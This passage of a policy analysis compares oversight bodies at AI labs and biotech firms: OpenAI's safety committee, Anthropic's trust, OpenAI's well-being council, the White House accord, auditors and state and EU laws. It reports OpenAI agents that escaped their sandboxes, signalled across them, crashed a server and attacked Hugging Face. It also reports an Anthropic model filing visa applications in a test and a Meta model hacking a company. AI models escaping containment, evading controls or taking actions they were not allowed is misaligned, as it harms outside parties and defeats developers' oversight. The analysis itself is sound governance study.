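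The two boards, however, overlap almost completely. In early September 2026, nine of the foundation's ten directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board, so if the foundation dismissed the company's directors, most of its own directors would be removing themselves from that board. Not For Private Gain also found that six of the ten had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. D'Angelo's company, for example, is a major customer. The foundation also owns a stake in OpenAI worth close to $200 billion, which would lose value if halting a release hurt the company.

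OpenAI had promised to appoint a second director who would serve only on the foundation's board, and that September it chose Paul Christiano. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and was later one of Anthropic's first trustees. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he joined the Safety and Security Committee and attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. He is probably the committee member most qualified to judge whether an AI system might act against its developers' wishes. He also advises the US government's AI testing centre, where he recuses himself from matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

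The committee's members work part-time, and there is no public evidence that they have their own staff. The foundation made its first full-time hires only in March 2026. Although the foundation's committee is supposed to be able to stop the company, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at the Musk trial that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the foundation a "grantmaking organization".

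OpenAI has not published the contract that gives the committee its approval rights, or said which decisions count as "safety and security". The committee's power may also not last. Fortune (2026) quoted a critic who would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement because the structure made it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price.

### Two delays

The committee has used its power at least twice, according to Kolter, who testified in May 2026 that it had "sort of formally requested a delay". He said that on many other occasions the committee had also held up a model by asking for more information before its final review, and that managers had not pushed back.

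If Kolter is right, the committee is consequential, because a delay is enough to meet the test. His evidence is also better than most of the evidence about the biotechnology boards. He testified under oath while he was still doing the job, whereas West was recalling an 18-month delay about ten years later. But the case was about whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission, so the company had an interest in showing that its nonprofit was doing something.

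Outsiders don't know which models the committee delayed, for how long, or what OpenAI changed in the meantime, so they can't tell whether a delay was a week's wait for a missing test result or a serious confrontation over a dangerous model. The lack of pushback from managers could mean that they respect the committee, or that it has never asked for anything expensive. Nobody has reported the committee refusing a release outright.

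OpenAI's agreement with the attorneys general requires it to publish a report on its mission at least once a year. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to explain in the first report when and how the committee used its power.

### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

A far more serious test came in the summer of 2026, while OpenAI was evaluating unreleased models. The company runs these evaluations in sandboxes, which are supposed to isolate AI agents from the internet and one another. Not For Private Gain gives the following account, based on OpenAI's technical report.

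From May 12, agents in different sandboxes exchanged messages on an improvised message board. A team at OpenAI noticed this but did not understand what it meant. On June 27 the company's responders connected some suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation, but advised that stopping it "was not required". On July 4 the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched the server and resumed the evaluations three days later.

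The agents then found another way out. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and took more than 17,000 actions over a weekend. They stole credentials and copied private code. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible, and Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack by then.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the Safety and Security Committee heard about any of the earlier warnings. The company has said that the committee would oversee its investigation, but has not publicly given it any other role in the affair. OpenAI has disclosed other cases of agents misbehaving in 2026, and there is no public record of the committee ordering a change in response to those either.

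The committee may have done more than OpenAI has revealed, but the known events resemble Advanced Cell Technology's failure to tell its advisers about the gaur, in that the people closest to the work did not think it was a matter for the board. A committee can halt only what it knows about. Kolter's two delays also concerned releases, and a review before release comes too late if the models do the damage during testing. The committee's remit covers how OpenAI develops models, so it could have demanded reports on escapes from the sandbox, but it is unknown whether it did.

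In August, OpenAI paused some training and evaluation of its next model, Astra, because it judged that the model might have reached a "critical" level of hacking skill. The company has not credited the pause to the committee. It attributed the decision to security standards that would let work on Astra resume once it had moved to better-protected systems.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is the nearest thing the company has to the stopping rule of a drug trial. It sets levels of dangerous capability in advance and calls for OpenAI to stop developing a model that reaches the critical level. But OpenAI had put off deciding which safeguards would make it safe to continue, and Astra reached that level before the company had specified them. So OpenAI had to choose them while waiting to finish a valuable product, the situation a stopping rule is meant to prevent. It restarted its largest training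 run on August 28 and released Astra that autumn.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's founders, several of whom had left OpenAI, let a group of outsiders choose most of the company's directors, rather than putting a nonprofit above the company or giving a committee control over releases.

Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 and gave it a special class of stock, Class T, which has no economic value but lets the trust elect and remove directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by the lawyers who drafted the arrangement, explains that the trust would at first elect one of five directors, then two, then three. The board now has seven seats, and the trust fills four.

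The trust itself has five seats, with one-year terms. Anthropic says that trustees hold no shares and are paid only for their time, which removes the largest financial conflict that OpenAI's foundation has. But Anthropic picked the first trustees, and it says that existing trustees choose new ones "in consultation with the company".

As of late October 2026, four of the five trustee seats were filled, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, is the chair and the only one of the original five trustees still serving. The others are Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who joined that month.

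The trustees are distinguished, but none of them made a career in AI safety. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the AI industry closely, read the document Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public and thought the trust looked like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body" (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). The trustees' lack of safety experience matters less than it would on an ethics advisory board, because their main job is to choose directors. But somebody has to recognise when a director is failing on a technical question, and Christiano, the trustee best placed to do so, left in 2024.

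The trust influences decisions about models indirectly. The trustees elect directors, the directors choose and supervise the chief executive, and the chief executive decides what to release. The company also consults the trust on changes to its safety policy and sends it reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards before release. The trust has a right to advance notice of certain steps, such as handing a sufficiently capable model to someone else. Unlike OpenAI's committee, the trustees cannot halt a release themselves.

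The trust has the right to elect a majority of the board, but it can lose that majority when a seat is empty. Jay Kreps, one of its directors, resigned in May 2026, and the trust had still not replaced him in early October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, two of whom were Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the president. According to the LessWrong post *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the chief executive has the deciding vote in a tie unless he has a conflict of interest. Amodei could therefore have broken a tie over releasing a model, though presumably not one over his own dismissal.

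### What the stock market listing changed

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company expected to keep about $117 billion from the public sale and a private sale alongside it. To prepare for the listing, Anthropic divided its stock into five classes, which are described in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on |
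|---|---|---|
| T | The trust | Electing and removing a majority of the directors |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the vote on most other matters, including the remaining directors |
| A | The public, and the founders as ordinary shareholders | The other 49.9% |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few limited matters |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires it |

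Public investors therefore can't outvote the founders and have no power over the trust's directors. If the founders can't agree among themselves, their share's votes are cast in the same proportions as the public's. The founders' share expires once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the founders' company for 90 days, while the trust's share does not expire.

The power to change or abolish the trust is more important. Before the listing, a large enough majority of investors could end it, and Fortune described a paper that preferred Anthropic's design to OpenAI's and pointed out this difference. Critics of Anthropic had long complained that this provision let the trust act only as long as it did not upset too many shareholders. They couldn't tell how many shareholders that was because Anthropic had not published the trust agreement. On October 22, four days before the company filed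 its S-1, a Wall Street Journal article in Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) still described the trust's rules as undisclosed.

According to Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, the founders and employees can now together overrule the trust. This protects the trust from investors who want faster profits. But two of the founders are the chief executive and the president, so the managers the trust is supposed to check could join a vote to override it.

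A reasonable argument for the change is that a formal procedure is better than a weekend of threats, which is how OpenAI's employees overruled their board in 2023 without having a vote. Employees who joined Anthropic because of its mission might also defend the trust against the founders. Still, they own shares, as OpenAI's employees did, and a falling share price would hurt them. The Irish Times (*After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?*, 2026) expects the company to spend its first years on the market asking investors for patience while it burns billions of dollars. Investors with too few votes to win could still push the share price down by selling.

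The listing had a smaller effect on the board's committees. Because the trust controls most of the board, Nasdaq's rules treat Anthropic as a "controlled company" and excuse it from some requirements. *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report carried by KSL, found that Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominations and governance committee, which would otherwise have to be independent. Anthropic also has a safety and risk committee. Its members are Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, who both hold board seats that the trust fills. Anthropic has not reported any decision that the safety and risk committee has changed.

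### What the trust has done

The trust's public record consists almost entirely of appointments. It has chosen directors, including Narasimhan and the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, and its members have chosen new trustees. Those choices may have affected many later decisions, but there is no publicly known case of the trust or the directors it elected delaying, changing or stopping a release that managers wanted.

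In October 2026 Dario Amodei said Anthropic had delayed its Mythos model for four months for safety reasons (Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*). The decision was costly and counts in the company's favour. But Anthropic has published no evidence that managers would have released the model sooner without the trust, so the delay cannot be credited to the trust.

The US government left a much clearer public record that summer. According to CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026), the Commerce Department sent a letter in June allowing Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to some partners, so the company evidently needed permission.

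The lack of a known case of the trust overruling management is weaker evidence against the trust than it would be against an advisory board. The trust is meant to work quietly, by electing directors who would object to a reckless release, and it has held a majority of the board's seats for only a short time. But a trust that had never influenced a decision would look the same from outside. The trust has not yet publicly opposed the founders, so nobody knows whether it would, or whether the employees would take its side.

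### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The other large American labs seem to have nothing similar. After Google rejected DeepMind's bid for independence, oversight of the lab stayed inside the company. Under DeepMind's published safety framework, internal councils review plans for dealing with dangerous capabilities. One of them, on artificial general intelligence, is led by Shane Legg, a DeepMind co-founder. Legg and his colleagues know the technology far better than most outside trustees could, but they work for the company whose plans they review. Above them is the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold about half of Alphabet's shareholder votes.

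Meta's Oversight Board rules on posts and accounts, not on whether to release an AI model. Meta published a framework for dangerous models in 2025, but it leaves decisions about them to company staff. Mark Zuckerberg is chief executive and holds a majority of the shareholder votes, so he can replace any director who opposes him.

Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a public benefit corporation in Nevada. It had dropped that status by May 2024, and SpaceX bought it in February 2026. Musk runs SpaceX and controls most of its votes.

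None of these three companies is known to have let outsiders block a release. They have had some of the same problems as the labs that did. In August 2026, Reuters relayed a report that a Meta model had hacked into another company during testing. Not For Private Gain attributes the incident to a badly configured test environment and considers it less serious than OpenAI's. Meta's directors could have voted to halt the testing over Zuckerberg's objections, but he could then have voted them out.

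## What do AI labs' outside advisers and auditors do today?

OpenAI's Expert Council on Well-Being and AI is the closest thing at a frontier AI lab to a biotechnology company's ethics advisory board. OpenAI chose the council's members, who advise on ethically difficult questions but can't make the company do anything. Outside auditors are newer to the industry. In September 2026, six companies promised to hire them under an agreement with the White House that has no penalties.

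### OpenAI's well-being council

OpenAI announced the council on October 14, 2025, with eight members, most of them researchers on technology and mental health. They included David Bickham of Boston Children's Hospital, who studies how social media affects young people, and Munmun De Choudhury, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech. Another member, Robert Ross, a former paediatrician who had run a large health foundation, had already advised OpenAI on its nonprofit, according to *OpenAI unveils “wellness” council; suicide prevention expert not included*. The lack of a suicide prevention expert was a serious gap, because families were suing OpenAI over suicides they blamed on ChatGPT.

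OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) describes a council that advises the company, asks questions and helps define healthy interactions with AI for people of all ages. OpenAI planned regular check-ins and recurring meetings on subjects such as how ChatGPT should behave in sensitive situations. The council has no authority over the company's decisions, and OpenAI wrote, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make". The council's remit covers the well-being of people who use ChatGPT and Sora, OpenAI's video generator, but not whether a model is too dangerous to build or release.

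By June 2026, OpenAI's list of members had shrunk to six. Andrew Przybylski, who studies technology and human behaviour, was among those no longer listed. OpenAI gave no reason for the change in the list itself.

OpenAI credits its advisers with some small effects. Before formally creating the council, the company consulted several of its future members about parental controls. It says they helped it decide which controls to build first and influenced the tone of the messages parents receive when a teenager seems to be in distress. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) adds that the company worked with the council and a network of doctors on a feature that lets adults name a trusted contact. These claims are believable, but they come from the company and concern features it already wanted to build, so they are a weaker test of the council's influence than its advice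 on erotica.

### The advice on adult mode

Hours after OpenAI introduced the council, Sam Altman announced on X that ChatGPT would allow erotica for adults. He had not warned his own staff, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation. The council had first met only the week before, so even if OpenAI mentioned the plan then, the members had little time to advise on it before it became public.

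The council discussed adult mode with OpenAI in January 2026, and its members unanimously objected. They argued that erotic conversations could make people emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would find ways to access them. One member, thinking of users who had killed themselves after becoming attached to the chatbot, warned that OpenAI might create a "sexy suicide coach". The company had already told the council that it intended to go ahead.

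The members had good reason to worry about minors. OpenAI planned to estimate users' ages with software rather than check their identity documents, and at one point the software classed about 12% of minors as adults. About 100 million people under 18 used ChatGPT each week, so if the error rate was the same for all of them, about 12 million could have been classed as adults. OpenAI told the Journal that its software performed to industry standards and that no such system could be perfect, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*.

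OpenAI kept working on adult mode. In early March it postponed the launch, saying that it had higher priorities but still planned to release the feature. Later that month the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved it indefinitely. In September, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that adult mode still had no launch date.

The company eventually did what its advisers wanted, but investors and employees had also objected. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) suggests that the investors may have been decisive. Some of them asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with little upside. Employees doubted that erotica had much to do with the company's mission. Engineers also found that models trained on sexual material produced descriptions of illegal acts, which were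 difficult to filter out. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* similarly links the decision to employees and investors, and places the council's opposition earlier.

The timing is also evidence against the council's influence, since OpenAI continued with adult mode for about two months after hearing its unanimous objection. But the council's advice may have had a delayed effect. OpenAI said it would wait for long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment, and emotional attachment was one of the council's two main concerns. The Journal published the members' warnings between the March postponement and the decision to shelve the feature, which gave anyone worried about OpenAI's reputation a much more memorable reason to worry. Someone had told the newspaper about the meeting, and that disclosure may have done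 more to stop adult mode than the meeting itself.

Axon also retreated only after a dispute with its advisers became public, but in that case the mass resignation left little doubt about the cause. Nobody has shown that OpenAI would have launched adult mode if the council had never met. The council was probably one of several causes, and it may not have been a necessary one.

### The White House accord

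On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies' signers as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk. Musk signed for his AI business, xAI, and the White House lists its owner, SpaceX, as the signatory. Microsoft and Amazon, which also build large models, are not among the six.

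The accord is two pages long and asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of checks:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and deployment. They should cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
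3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the company's directors receives reports from everyone above and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

This resembles the way listed companies check their accounts. Managers keep the books, internal and external auditors test them, and both sets of auditors report to a committee of directors. It could help with the lack of access that most of the biotechnology boards faced. Advanced Cell Technology's ethicists knew about a project only if a manager thought to mention it. Under the accord, directors should hear from two groups assigned to look for problems. If OpenAI had had such a team before its agents attacked Hugging Face, its directors might have learned in May or June that agents were exchanging messages between sandboxes, provided the team had understood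 what this meant.

The fourth layer would require little change at OpenAI, whose Safety and Security Committee can already halt a release. Anthropic also has a safety and risk committee. The layer would add more at Meta and SpaceX, though Zuckerberg and Musk could vote out a director who displeased them. Mascellino also does not list the power to stop a release among the committee's duties.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, although the signatories accepted that turning its measures into law might eventually make sense.

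The companies may still find it awkward to break their commitments. Trump's AI task force soon began telling labs to report incidents, and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Its first action followed an incident in which an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during a test, according to a State Department spokesman cited by Gold (2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). A company that needs official permission to share a model, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5, also has reasons outside the accord to keep the administration happy. But this pressure depends on officials' current priorities, and they could as easily use it to hurry a release as to delay one.

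### The December deadlines

The accord originally had no dates, but on December 3 the task force and the six companies agreed on some. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them, based on a White House statement.

| Date | What each company has committed to |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
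| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

The last commitment is weaker than the others because each company only "will aim to" have the committee meet by then, according to the statement reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Faisal (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that a company faces no penalty for missing any of the dates. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as "nonbinding".

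More importantly, auditors have no date by which they must finish an audit. A company could meet the deadline by hiring a firm on December 31 and still have no findings a year later.

The order of the dates is also odd, because the companies must hire their auditors a month before they need any minimum standards to audit against. This is defensible if the auditors spend January learning how the company works. It could even help, because an experienced auditor might notice that a proposed standard is too vague to test. But an auditor who helps write the standard will later be checking its own work. The standards are also internal, so each company could set an easy one and pass.

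The auditor's job has also become less clear. Under the September text, the auditor assesses whether the company's controls work. Under the December statement, the internal team and the auditor "monitor model safety", which might mean testing the models themselves. A firm could confirm that a lab ran every evaluation it had promised without knowing whether those evaluations would catch a dangerous model. Checking controls and testing models require different people, and a company that wanted an audit that raised few problems would presumably choose to have only its controls checked.

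### Who chooses and pays the auditors?

Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that assesses companies' cybersecurity and AI controls. In *Schellman CEO*, published in Fortune that November, Desai (2026) complained that the accord calls for independent assessments without defining who is qualified to make them, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two labs could therefore meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality.

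Desai gives the example of a firm that accepts a narrow scope, runs its tests and issues a favourable report. Customers may take the report as an endorsement of the whole system, even though the audit never covered the biggest risks. The firm may also have helped design the controls it is approving. Desai wants minimum qualifications for auditors, published methods, disclosure of commercial relationships before the work starts, and an outside review of the auditors' quality. She also suggests accreditation, in which a recognised body certifies that a firm is competent and impartial.

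Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, as Fortune discloses, so it would benefit from rules that favoured accredited firms. It has many competitors. Umesh (2026), in *Deloitte rolls out new AI controls and assurance offering for enterprise use*, reported in August that Deloitte was expanding its own services for checking companies' AI. *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* (Duggan, 2026), published by the accounting firm EY, advises directors on the accord. The gaps Desai describes are real, and auditors are well placed to notice them, but the firms arguing for more rigorous auditing are often the ones that would be paid for it.

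Their interest may also affect which remedies they emphasise. Disclosure, qualifications and accreditation would all still let the lab choose, pay and replace its auditor. Congress took those powers away from the managers of listed companies after Enron. The published commitments require only that the company hire an auditor, but the accord already provides for a committee of independent directors, so the companies could easily let that committee hire the auditor, set the fee and decide the scope.

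A lab can approach several firms until it finds one whose terms it likes, and the accord doesn't require it to reveal how many it approached. The 2009 undercover test of commercial review boards suggests that a lenient reviewer may not be hard to find.

Accreditation would make shopping around harder, but it is unclear who should do the accrediting. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, so they may end up writing the rules for their own auditors. Professional bodies could also do it. Desai mentions a joint offering from AICPA (the American accountants' association) and AIUC (which certifies AI agents) that combines a standard examination of a company's security controls with quarterly technical tests of its agents. But it was designed for agents that businesses buy and use, and it may not work as well for an unreleased model that might break out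 of its test environment.

There is a reasonable case against very strict rules now. Desai herself accepts that accountants understand controls and evidence, while technical evaluators understand how models behave, and that neither group can judge everything. Few people can recognise a dangerous capability in a frontier model, and many of them have worked for a lab or depend on one for access. If the rules exclude everyone with such ties, labs may end up with auditors who are independent but easy to fool. Members of Advanced Cell Technology's board made a similar case for choosing sympathetic ethicists. The argument is stronger for auditors because the knowledge they need really is scarce, but it supports disclosing the ties rather than ignoring them.

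Desai thinks the real test will come when an auditor finds something the lab does not want to hear. Under the accord, the finding goes to the board committee, which is supposed to make sure the company fixes the problem. Mascellino's account mentions no duty to publish the finding, so outsiders may never learn of it if the company and the committee disagree with the auditor.

### What the law requires

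Legislators have mostly required labs to disclose information rather than submit to audits. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act all apply to developers of the largest models. The two state laws put their main duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

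| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 2027, as amended in March 2026 | Duties on general-purpose models since August 2025; fines for breaking them since August 2026 |
| Safety framework | The company must publish one and follow it | The company must publish one and follow it | The company must assess and reduce systemic risks; under a voluntary code, it sends its framework to regulators |
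| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for staff who work on safety risks, and an anonymous internal channel | No special protection; the state's general labour law applies | Protection under the EU's whistleblower directive |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

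The state laws may not last. The White House has proposed that Congress override state AI laws, though Congress had not enacted the proposal by July 2026, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*.

SB 53 could give the accord some of the legal force it lacks. The law lets a company decide most of what goes into its safety framework but requires the company to follow it. If a lab's framework promised a yearly test of its controls by an outside auditor, skipping the audit could violate California law. The lab could later remove the promise, but it would have to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days. When it releases a new model, it must also disclose how far outside evaluators took part in assessing the catastrophic risks. However, the $1 million fine is only 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just large enough for the law to cover, and a far smaller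 share for the biggest labs.

The EU comes closest to requiring an outside check. Companies can sign its code of practice to show that they are complying with the AI Act, and those that sign are generally expected to bring in independent evaluators for their riskiest models. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they search and cannot find anyone qualified. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025. Under the Act, the European Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so. Unlike an auditor, it can order a company to restrict the model or withdraw it from the market.

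California defines reportable incidents narrowly. The definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and theft of a model or loss of control over one if somebody is killed or injured. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, if this makes a catastrophe materially more likely. As far as is known, the attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI might have had to report it only if the agents' behaviour met the test for deception. California also requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using models internally, which is where the attack began. Both kinds of report are confidential, and the state will publish only anonymised totals of incidents, starting in 2027.

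Employees can fill some of these gaps, as Eli Lilly's former sales representatives did over Zyprexa. California now forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe to the authorities or to a manager with power to investigate. Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company, and must normally pass the reports to the company's directors at least once a quarter. A board committee could therefore learn of a problem that managers had left out of their own reports.

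But SB 53 protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious safety risks. An engineer on another team would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects people who report illegal conduct, and much of what worries people about AI is legal. SB 53 doesn't cover members of an outside council, because they are not employees. The EU's directive also covers contractors and non-executive directors, but it protects them for reporting breaches of the law, and OpenAI's advisers objected to a product that was probably lawful for adults. SB 53 also offers no reward like the one Lilly's whistleblowers received, so a safety researcher with valuable shares in a lab may risk losing a lot by speaking out, with no financial gain to offset it.

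## Which proposed designs would fit AI labs, and where does the comparison with biotechnology fail?

Years before the White House accord, researchers had proposed fairly detailed designs for AI lab oversight bodies. They borrowed mainly from hospitals, banks and existing company boards, so their designs suit a lab only to the extent that it resembles those institutions.

### An ethics board that reviews releases

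In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) divide the design of a board into five choices: its responsibilities, legal form, membership, way of making decisions, and resources. They don't recommend a single design, because they think the right choices depend on the company.

Of the board's proposed responsibilities, reviewing each model before release comes most directly from medicine, where an institutional review board (IRB) reviews each study. The AI board would consider safety and ethics more broadly than an IRB, which focuses on protecting research volunteers. It could also advise the directors, check how the company manages risk, interpret its ethical principles and take reports from whistleblowers.

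A board inside the company gets information more easily, but managers can dissolve it, and members who annoy them have little protection. A separate legal entity, like Meta's Oversight Board, can bind the company by contract. Schuett and colleagues point out that even then, the worst legal consequence of ignoring the board is liability for breach of contract. A company that ignored an IRB would be breaking the law, so the proposed board would resemble an IRB more in the job it does than in its legal power.

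One proposal is for a special committee to choose the first members and for the board to then choose their successors, which might have helped Google avoid some of its trouble. Nobody should be able to remove members because of their decisions. Getting enough of the members' time is harder. Axon's board held only two official meetings a year, and members who attended both received $15,000 plus travel. A part-time board may not be able to review a lab's risk management properly, but few qualified people would take the job full-time.

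A company can also mislead its board without lying, for example by hiding an important fact in a long document. Schuett and colleagues therefore want members to build relationships with a few trusted employees and compare what they hear with other sources. The board should be able to call emergency meetings itself, and the company should fund it indirectly, perhaps by putting money in a trust years ahead.

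They claim only modest benefits, because most ethics boards would duplicate work that somebody in the company already does, and safety staff might become less careful if they expected the board to catch their mistakes. They still think a second check is worth having when the stakes are high. They suggest further research on a board with the right to appoint company directors. Anthropic created a trust with that right the same year.

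### An auditor inside the company

The other main proposal is modelled on practice at banks and listed companies rather than in medicine. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argues that labs should employ a team of auditors who report to the directors instead of to managers. The auditors would tell the directors how far to trust managers' reports on how dangerous a model is, but would not manage risks themselves.

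For example, a lab may promise to pause development if its safeguards are too weak for a model's abilities. A pause is expensive, so the people who judge the safeguards have a strong reason to find them adequate. Internal auditors could attend meetings, interview staff and read documents to find out whether anyone had seriously considered pausing.

Schuett admits that managers often find informal ways to influence their auditors, and that few people understand both auditing and AI. Audits can also delay a release. OpenAI spent six months assessing and improving GPT-4 before releasing it, and Schuett thinks an auditor might have added weeks or months by finding flaws in the assessment.

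Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, distinguish between auditing a model, the systems around it (such as access controls and monitoring), and how the company makes decisions. An audit of a model gives the most direct evidence of danger but goes out of date fastest, because people keep finding new ways around the model's safeguards. An audit of decision-making stays useful for longer and delays releases less.

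Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI model releases come about every 110 days, or more than three times a year. A panel that met twice a year, as Axon's did, would miss some of them. Such a panel would probably do more good by reviewing the rules for releasing models than by reviewing every model.

Most companies had adopted little of this by the end of 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined 12 companies' published safety policies and found that only three had a board risk committee overseeing safety. In most cases, the chief executive kept wide discretion over whether to go ahead. The study gave Anthropic a low mark for lacking such a committee, though Anthropic had one by the time it went public in 2026.

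### Do voluntary bodies delay regulation?

Some critics think companies set up ethics programmes mainly to keep legislators away. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, found this charge "difficult to dismiss". By then, at least 84 initiatives had published ethical principles for AI, most of them too vague for a developer to act on. A company gave up nothing by signing up, but it improved its reputation and gave policymakers a reason not to pass new rules.

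Mittelstadt was writing about principles. An ethics board could serve the same purpose, but it is hard to show that one has. In Geron's case, abortion politics had already made it very difficult for Congress to agree on rules for embryo research, and nobody has identified a vote that the ethics board changed.

AI labs' voluntary promises have sometimes led to legislation. OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and California's SB 53 later required large developers to have such frameworks. But the law still leaves most of the content to each company, which was the main weakness of the voluntary version. Voluntary schemes may therefore do more to shape regulation than to delay it. Delay is a fairer criticism of the White House accord, since the administration asked companies to police themselves while proposing to override state AI laws.

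Schuett reasonably replies that people can support these bodies without treating them as a substitute for law. He writes that developers should not be able to "grade their own homework", and expects that regulation will eventually be necessary and may require internal audit. Until then, a lab without an oversight body might face no check at all. A lab could show good faith by supporting a law that makes its own oversight body compulsory.

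### Doctors, drug companies and AI labs

Mittelstadt also gives four reasons to doubt that AI developers can copy medical ethics. Doctors share a basic aim, the patient's health, and owe patients a legal duty. They have a long professional history, including scandals that led to specific rules. They use tested methods, such as review committees, to turn principles into practice. And they can lose their licences. AI developers come from many fields, work for companies whose first duty is to shareholders, and need no licence. One study he cites found that the main code of ethics for computing professionals had little effect on software engineers' decisions.

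These are differences between AI developers and doctors, but the stem cell companies were not treating patients. Like AI developers, their scientists worked for shareholders, and in 1999 nobody had to approve their embryo research. In this respect an AI lab is much more like Geron than like a hospital, or even Eli Lilly, which needed permission for its drug trials.

Geron could not have sold a treatment made from its stem cells without the FDA's approval, so its ethics board was never the last check on a dangerous product, whereas an AI lab's own oversight body might be. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) found that labs define safety, test their own models against that definition and interpret the results, and do not have to justify their decisions in any forum. The paper rated the FDA's oversight of medical AI adequate or strong on five of six measures.

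That was in April 2026, and European and US officials have since become more involved. Still, when OpenAI delayed its Astra model in August, a White House official said the company had "voluntarily informed" the administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

AI labs have no strong regulator, which makes their advisers weaker but more necessary. A lab that rejects advice usually has less to fear than Pfizer would have had if it had continued its torcetrapib trial. But if the advisers are wrong or absent, there may be nobody else to stop a release.

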